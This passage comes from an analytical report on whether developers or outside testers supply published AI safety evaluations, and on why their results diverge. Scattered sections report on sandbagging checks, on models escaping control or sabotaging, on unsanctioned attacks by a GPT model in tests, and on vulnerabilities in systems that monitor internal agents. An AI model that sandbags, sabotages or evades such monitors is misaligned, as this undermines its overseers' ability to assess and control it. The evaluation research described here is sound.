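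Now suppose the government also has 60 unpublished results on Alder. If it published them, developers' share of published results would fall from 26% to 16%, even though the developers had done nothing differently.

### Counting results

The largest count of real results comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined leaderboards, the output of common testing software and contributions from volunteers. By June 2026 it had about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

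When a model's scores come from a single party, that party is usually an outsider rather than the developer. For example, of the 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 had scores only from outsiders, six only from their developers, and 12 from both.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the combinations involving agent benchmarks and 12.5% of those involving general ones. These were the two highest rates for any benchmark type, so the rate for the whole collection is probably no more than about 15%. GPT-5 has 213 results from 19 organisations, and 27 of them (13%) came from OpenAI.

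For safety benchmarks the developer-only rate was 0.8%, but this category is a poor match for dangerous-capability testing. It mixes Cybench and CyberGym with tests for toxic language and other unwanted output. An AI model sorted the benchmarks into types using only their names, and the researchers then checked its work and corrected some labels.

The way its makers built the collection also favours outsiders. Anyone who runs a leaderboard can put hundreds of models through the same test and add hundreds of results at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that evaluations which need no private information are inherently easier to scale. An uplift trial or a week of red-teaming by virologists may produce no standard score, so a collection like this is likely to miss it. The researchers warn that their main source is a growing community repository and doesn't cover everything that is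 public.

A count of results also treats every result as equally informative. The researchers examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark. They looked for two basic settings needed to repeat the test: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The developers' reports gave neither, and the outsiders' reports gave about 17% of the settings on average.

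The opposite is true of system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card adds eight tests to the 13 from 2025, and developers ran all 21. These entries would not visibly change the total in a collection of 102,000, but results of this kind determine which safeguards a model gets.

The share can also vary widely between similar models. Outsiders supplied all the early evidence on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, while the main figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from its developer, Moonshot.

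### Counting reports

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 sources that appeared later. The comparison covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labelers.

Of the 248 later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for its own model and for other companies' models. The developers' share therefore depends on two choices:

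| Sources in the count | Mixed sources left off the developers' side | Mixed sources on the developers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Later sources only | 17 of 248 (7%) | 37 of 248 (15%) |
| Release reports and later sources | 203 of 434 (47%) | 223 of 434 (51%) |

The study's breakdown by quarter suggests that the figure of 186 counts each model release once, including releases whose reports had nothing on some or all of the seven subjects. Starting from models will always turn up developers' documents. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for studies of the seven subjects, which will mostly turn up work by other people. The ratio between the two groups therefore depends partly on how the researchers searched, and they did not present it as a measure of who produces the evidence.

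They mainly compared how detailed the reports were, scoring each from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between providers and countries, outsiders' odds of a higher score were at least nine times those of developers on every subject.

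Some of that gap was to be expected, because the outside papers had passed peer review and were about the subject in question, while a release report has to cover everything from pricing to programming. But the gap is large, and a simple count of sources hides it. As a rough illustration, leaving out the mixed sources and weighting each remaining source by the average score for its side lowers the developers' share from 49% to about 22%.

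The developers' share also depends on the subject. Only 8% of the release reports had anything on the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them because they cannot see a company's contracts or payroll. Developers therefore supply most of the little evidence there is. Something similar could happen with dangerous capabilities whenever a test needs a closed model without its safeguards and the developer does not give outsiders access to one.

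These percentages can't be applied directly to tests for weapons or hacking. The researchers looked at reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because biosecurity and similar subjects were outside the study's scope. Those reports would make up much of the non-developer share in a count of dangerous-capability testing.

### Counting tests by who wrote them

Different sources agree most closely when they classify the evidence by who wrote it. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, sorted them by where their authors worked. Academics and nonprofits wrote 69 (48%) without any company, companies wrote 30 (21%) alone, and the two groups wrote the other 45 (31%) together.

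Companies wrote or co-wrote 52% of the datasets and wrote 21% alone. Some of these companies presumably do not develop models, which would make the developers' share lower. In the three system cards from spring 2025, developers wrote none of the 13 benchmarks alone and co-wrote four (31%).

Both counts are incomplete. The review dates from 2024 and covers only open datasets, so it leaves out the private tests that developers have written for their own use. The system-card tally includes private tests, but only in biology and chemistry. Since then, OpenAI has written biology tests such as Bio-Probe by itself, so developers' share of authorship may be rising.

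Dataset writing is also fairly concentrated. People from 156 organisations wrote the 144 datasets, but 101 of those organisations had worked on just one, while the top five had each worked on at least 13. Counting organisations would make the field look much more diverse than counting datasets does.

### Counting companies and products

Some studies count the companies that publish any evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only those four and Amazon named the outsiders they had contracted to evaluate risks.

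By this count, more companies credited outside testers than published their own risk results on time. But a company can name a contractor without publishing what the contractor found, so the count doesn't show that outsiders supply most of the evidence. The timing requirement also matters. Google published biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but is not among the four, possibly because its fuller report came out in June, after the model was already in use.

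In this index, "risk" covers a model's general limitations and trustworthiness as well as catastrophic dangers. The researchers also relied on information from the companies that chose to take part. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the research team compiled the other six. Companies that prepared their own scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into reporting.

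Disclosure is rarer for AI agents sold or released as products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty-five had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and documented it for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the index's website.

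Even a yes-or-no count of outside testing can be difficult. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, had the security firm PacketLabs try to break into its Breeze agents but published no method or results, so readers can learn almost nothing from this outside test.

Evidence about agents is also hard to classify, because most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. When OpenAI tests GPT and publishes the result, that is first-party evidence about GPT but third-party evidence about an agent that a smaller company has built on it. It may be weak evidence about the agent, whose behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Someone counting evidence about products would have to decide whether to include OpenAI's test and how to classify it.

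These studies measure how common disclosure is, so they cannot show what share of the published evidence comes from developers. Five of the 30 agents (17%) had internal results, and four of the 13 companies (31%) had timely risk results. Low disclosure rates can reflect badly on developers, but they do not show that outsiders have published the missing evidence.

### Where to put work done with a developer's help

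These counts don't handle second-party testing consistently. The social-impact study left it out. The repository behind Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* has a label for collaborative results, but the paper describes the collection as containing only first-party and third-party sources, so joint work is either missing or filed under one of the two. The labels also depend on how the people who reported the results described their own relationship to the developer.

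This omission probably matters more for dangerous capabilities than for most subjects. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders who receive private information from developers mostly test for biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related risks. They have done little to assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate against a clearly defined threat. Reclassifying this second-party work as developer or independent work could therefore noticeably change the developers' share of capability results but barely affect their share of the evidence on whether safeguards are sufficient.

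Some recent work does not fit the usual units. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes outsiders who work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access as employees. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026, examining the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, did similar work at OpenAI in July and August.

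These assessments were short and involved only a few people, but they covered things that no test through an ordinary connection could reach. They produced findings about a company rather than benchmark scores, so they would add one or two documents to a count of reports but nothing to a count of results. A reader could reasonably class them as outside evidence because METR's staff did the work, though another could object that the staff depended on the developer for access to everything they saw.

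OpenAI's gpt-oss raises a milder version of the same question. Outsiders criticised drafts of the company's risk assessment for that model and recommended changes. They may have improved OpenAI's tests without running any, but a count based on who ran the tests would leave them out.

One could also count testing organisations instead of results or reports. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, so it would be one of ten organisations, a share of 10%. This is close to OpenAI's 13% share of the public GPT-5 results by coincidence. Most of those results came from people running public benchmarks, while readers learned of the nine testers' findings largely through OpenAI's own system card.

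Company rankings do not solve the problem either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and the variety of outsiders it works with. That is a sensible way to grade a company, but readers can't tell from the grade how much of the evidence came from whom.

### What stays unpublished

These figures cover only published testing, and much testing is never published. For instance, most of CAISI's work with American developers has not led to a public report. Developers also hold back results, and because they can test a model far more often than outsiders can, their share of all testing is probably higher than their share of published testing.

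Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for model developers for their social-impact study, and the interviews suggest some reasons why results stay private. One interviewee, at a commercial company, said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Developers had reported it fairly often until the autumn of 2023, so they evidently knew how.

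Developers' share of the published evidence can fall because outsiders are publishing more or because developers are publishing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a decline in developers' transparency in 2025 and notes that the leading models rarely come with results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

The size of that decline is uncertain. Wan and colleagues report that the average score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but they had also rewritten the index, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Some indicators became stricter, which explains part of the fall. Part of it is also real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

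Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find nothing and "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist. They also asked every company for corrections, but fewer than a quarter replied at all, and four gave substantive comments. Companies may therefore have run tests they never described in a fair number of the cases marked "None found".

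### Estimates for dangerous-capability testing

The available figures support a range for each unit, with very different degrees of confidence.

| Unit | Developers' share | What moves the figure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in leading developers' system cards, by runner | About 90 to 100% | Whether an outsider's summarised findings count as a result | Fairly high for biology in 2025, moderate for other subjects |
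| Results on public benchmarks, by reporter | About 1 to 15% | The type of benchmark and the number of models on each leaderboard | High that outsiders supply most of them, low for an exact figure |
| Reports on social impacts | 7 to 51% | Whether release reports count | Low as a guide to dangerous capabilities |
| Tests, by author | 0 to 21% alone, 31 to 52% with joint work | Joint authorship, private tests and companies that do not develop models | Moderate |

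The first two rows are the most useful, and they differ so much because the tests they cover hardly overlap. One covers a few tests that developers chose for safety decisions, often run on versions of a model that nobody else could use. The other covers a very large number of tests that anyone can run, most of them unrelated to severe harm.

Developers probably ran the tests behind more than half of the published dangerous-capability results for the leading closed American models. Their system cards each report many tests but often give outsiders' findings only a few sentences, and the American government publishes little about American models. UK AISI, METR and SecureBio have published enough of their own work to keep the developers' share well below 100%. This is a judgement from incomplete records, and a careful count could prove it wrong, particularly for hacking, where outsiders can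 run public benchmarks on released models.

Outsiders have probably run more than half of the published tests of Chinese open-weight models, because most of the developers published little on severe risks until the autumn of 2026. That share could fall quickly if Moonshot, Tencent and others publish fuller system cards.

A modest project could replace both guesses with real figures. Researchers would choose perhaps a dozen models, collect every public result on biology, cyber and autonomy for each, and record who wrote the test, who ran it, who paid and who provided access. Reed and colleagues have already done the slowest part, reading the reports closely, for three models and one subject.

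## Do outside tests give different answers from developers' own?

Outside tests sometimes give different answers, but developers and outsiders have rarely assessed the same thing closely enough to compare their results. In most of the comparable cases, the outsider agreed with the developer's overall conclusion about risk but disagreed about a number or the strength of the developer's argument. Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. The published evidence is rarely detailed enough to show whether bias explains the rest.

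### How fast is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The best-documented disagreement concerns Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

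METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

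METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about 15 interviews and an examination of internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

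The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

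METR did not test any unreleased models for this work. It used records and interviews and worked from the same figures as the August report, so differences in elicitation, token budget or safeguards can't explain why the two disagreed. The remaining possible explanations are interpretation, wording and possibly incentive. Anthropic had incentives in both directions, because crossing a threshold brings more scrutiny but rapid progress may appeal to investors.

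Part of the gap may come from Anthropic and METR comparing different quantities. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. On this simple reading, progress could have doubled while AI's own contribution stayed below a factor of two. Even so, Anthropic's public wording left out how close its estimate was and how uncertain.

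Some estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that such a figure could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If research depends equally on people's work and on computing for experiments, and the computing stays fixed, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much work. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra raises this to roughly ten times as much. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some colleagues disagree.

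In an early November securities filing, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it said in the amended filing that it had. The company therefore reached much the same position as METR within days, although no public evidence shows that METR's work caused the change.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic used its right to redact parts of the November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched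 his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but have to trust METR on much of the rest. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would have let other researchers debate them.

METR was under pressure too, and noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and capabilities.

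### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims several times before, with mixed results. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw an unredacted draft and agreed with the claim, but acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

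METR was much more critical of the February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey of its staff as evidence, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it. That possibility became the central issue in November.

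Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but can't easily discover that the developer measured something wrongly.

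### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment and safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other, so this report counts the exercise as second-party testing.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a model that seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

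Each company also reported results that favoured its competitor. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* says, for example, that Anthropic found its own models made "quasi-spiritual" pronouncements more often than OpenAI's did. Anthropic also found that both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional. This is some evidence against the idea that developers always design tests to flatter themselves. But each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite.

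In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them but made more mistakes. OpenAI's models would therefore rank above Claude if the test were scored on correct answers, but below it if the test were scored on avoiding errors.

OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not exact because each company knew its own models better. The exercise mostly tested behaviour and safeguards, so it provides little evidence about whether either company underestimates dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expected such joint tests to remain rare.

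### Results on the same model

System cards should be a good place to compare developers' results with those of invited testers, but the two have often run different tests. In 2025, OpenAI and METR reached similar conclusions about GPT-5. OpenAI did not rate the model "High" for self-improvement, and METR's tests suggested that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research or escaping control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An AI review of the model's reasoning also suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's conclusion therefore rested partly on information from OpenAI.

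OpenAI's biology tests and those that SecureBio worked on also agreed about gpt-oss, putting the specially trained version at about the level of o3.

OpenAI's and UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict, but both can be true because the two tested different situations. OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks and found less misaligned behaviour than with the previous model. UK AISI simulated opportunities for an attack and found more unsanctioned attacks than with earlier models. The model may have become better behaved in ordinary office work and worse behaved when a hacking task gives it an opportunity to attack the wrong target.

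Estimates also differ because analysts include different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the acceleration in its capabilities index at about 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku model. METR's figure of about 1.9 included additional internal models. Anthropic and METR used the same index, and their estimates are well within each other's uncertainty.

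### How careful testers can get different scores

More attempts or a larger token budget can raise a score even if nobody is biased. For example, on a test with 100 hacking tasks and the usual token limit, a model might always solve 20, have a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of another 40, and never solve the last 40.

Suppose a model always solves 20 of a test's tasks, has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of another 40, and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 20 + (40 × 0.1), or 24 tasks. If another tester gives it ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, its chance of solving each of those 40 tasks rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its expected score rises to 46. If the second tester instead reported the average across all ten attempts, the expected score would stay at 24.

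Now suppose the model could always solve 15 of the hardest tasks if it had more tokens. Increasing the token limit would raise the one-attempt score from 24 to 39 and the ten-attempt score from 46 to 61. The model is the same, and each tester could defend its choice. Someone worried about a patient attacker would want the higher figure, while a customer who needs a reliable tool might care more about the lower one.

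Safeguards and model versions can have similarly large effects. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without filters. If one tester had that version and another had one with full safeguards, they could have published opposite findings on refusals.

The table gives the most likely explanation for several known differences. The last column shows whether the developer's interests could have influenced the result, not whether they did.

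| Subject | Developer's result | Outsider's result | Most likely cause | Possible role of incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on SecureBio's virology test | 59% | 44% | Scoring: one correct answer or all of them | Unlikely; OpenAI's score was the more worrying one |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's distance behind American models | About 2 months | About 8 months | Different benchmarks | Through the choice of benchmarks |
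| GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour | Less than its predecessor | More attacks than earlier models | Different tasks | Through the choice of tasks |
| Acceleration in Anthropic's index | About 1.7 | About 1.9 | Additional internal models | Small, given the uncertainty |
| Anthropic's August statement | Below 2 | About 2 | Wording and interpretation | Through the choice of wording |

### Biased insiders or badly equipped outsiders?

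Self-testing could bias results even if nobody cheats. A developer chooses the tests, the budget and when to stop looking for problems. Its staff may recheck an alarming score carefully but accept a reassuring one without much thought. A company can also publish a true statement that leaves out the uncertainty, as Anthropic did in its August report. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits that report with disclosing alarming information the company could have withheld.

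Defenders of self-testing reply that outsiders are more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities, because they may have only a few days with an unfamiliar model and no way to switch off its filters. This reply is strong where access is poor, but it also supports giving outsiders better access.

Both problems can make a dangerous model look safe. If a developer and a poorly equipped outsider both find little danger, their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If the outsider finds more danger than the developer did, the result is more informative, because poor access would not normally cause it. Testers still have to check that the model solved the task and didn't cheat or exploit a lenient scoring program.

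The direction of a developer's bias may also depend on the test. Companies want high scores on coding benchmarks that help sell their models, and low scores on tests that could delay a release. CAISI got a lower coding result for GLM-5.2 than Z.ai had claimed, which fits that pattern, but an ordinary difference in set-up could also explain the gap.

### What evidence could separate bias from method?

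In a good comparison, the developer and the outside tester would agree on the model version, tasks, tools, safeguards, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rules before seeing any results. Each would run the test, and a separate team would grade the transcripts without knowing who had produced them. Each side would then repeat the test with its preferred set-up. If a gap appeared only in the second round, it would come from differences in method. A large gap in the first round would suggest an error or bias in how someone ran or reported the test.

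They would need to allow for chance. In the hacking example, two identical one-attempt runs would differ by about two points on average.

A developer could still be biased in choosing its method. Detecting this would take many comparisons, to see whether the set-ups it chose consistently served its interests. An especially useful design would have each developer test its own and its competitors' models, and then have a neutral tester repeat the work. Favouritism should mainly affect a developer's results for its own models, whereas a harmless habit, such as using a small token budget, should affect its results for every company's models.

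Very little evidence shows whether outside tests of dangerous capabilities give different answers from developers' own. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues found gaps of more than 5% in 51.9% of the groups of results that came from several organisations, but these groups cover AI benchmarks in general. Their 180 direct comparisons of developers' and outsiders' results are more relevant, but the developers did not report basic settings, so nobody can rule out that differences in method explain any gaps.

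CAISI came closer when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its own set-up, though those scores were not for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Repeating that assessment and comparing the results with each company's own could show whether some developers consistently judge themselves more favourably than METR does. No published set of dangerous-capability tests appears to have been run by both developers and outside testers, with matched settings and on enough models to measure developers' bias.
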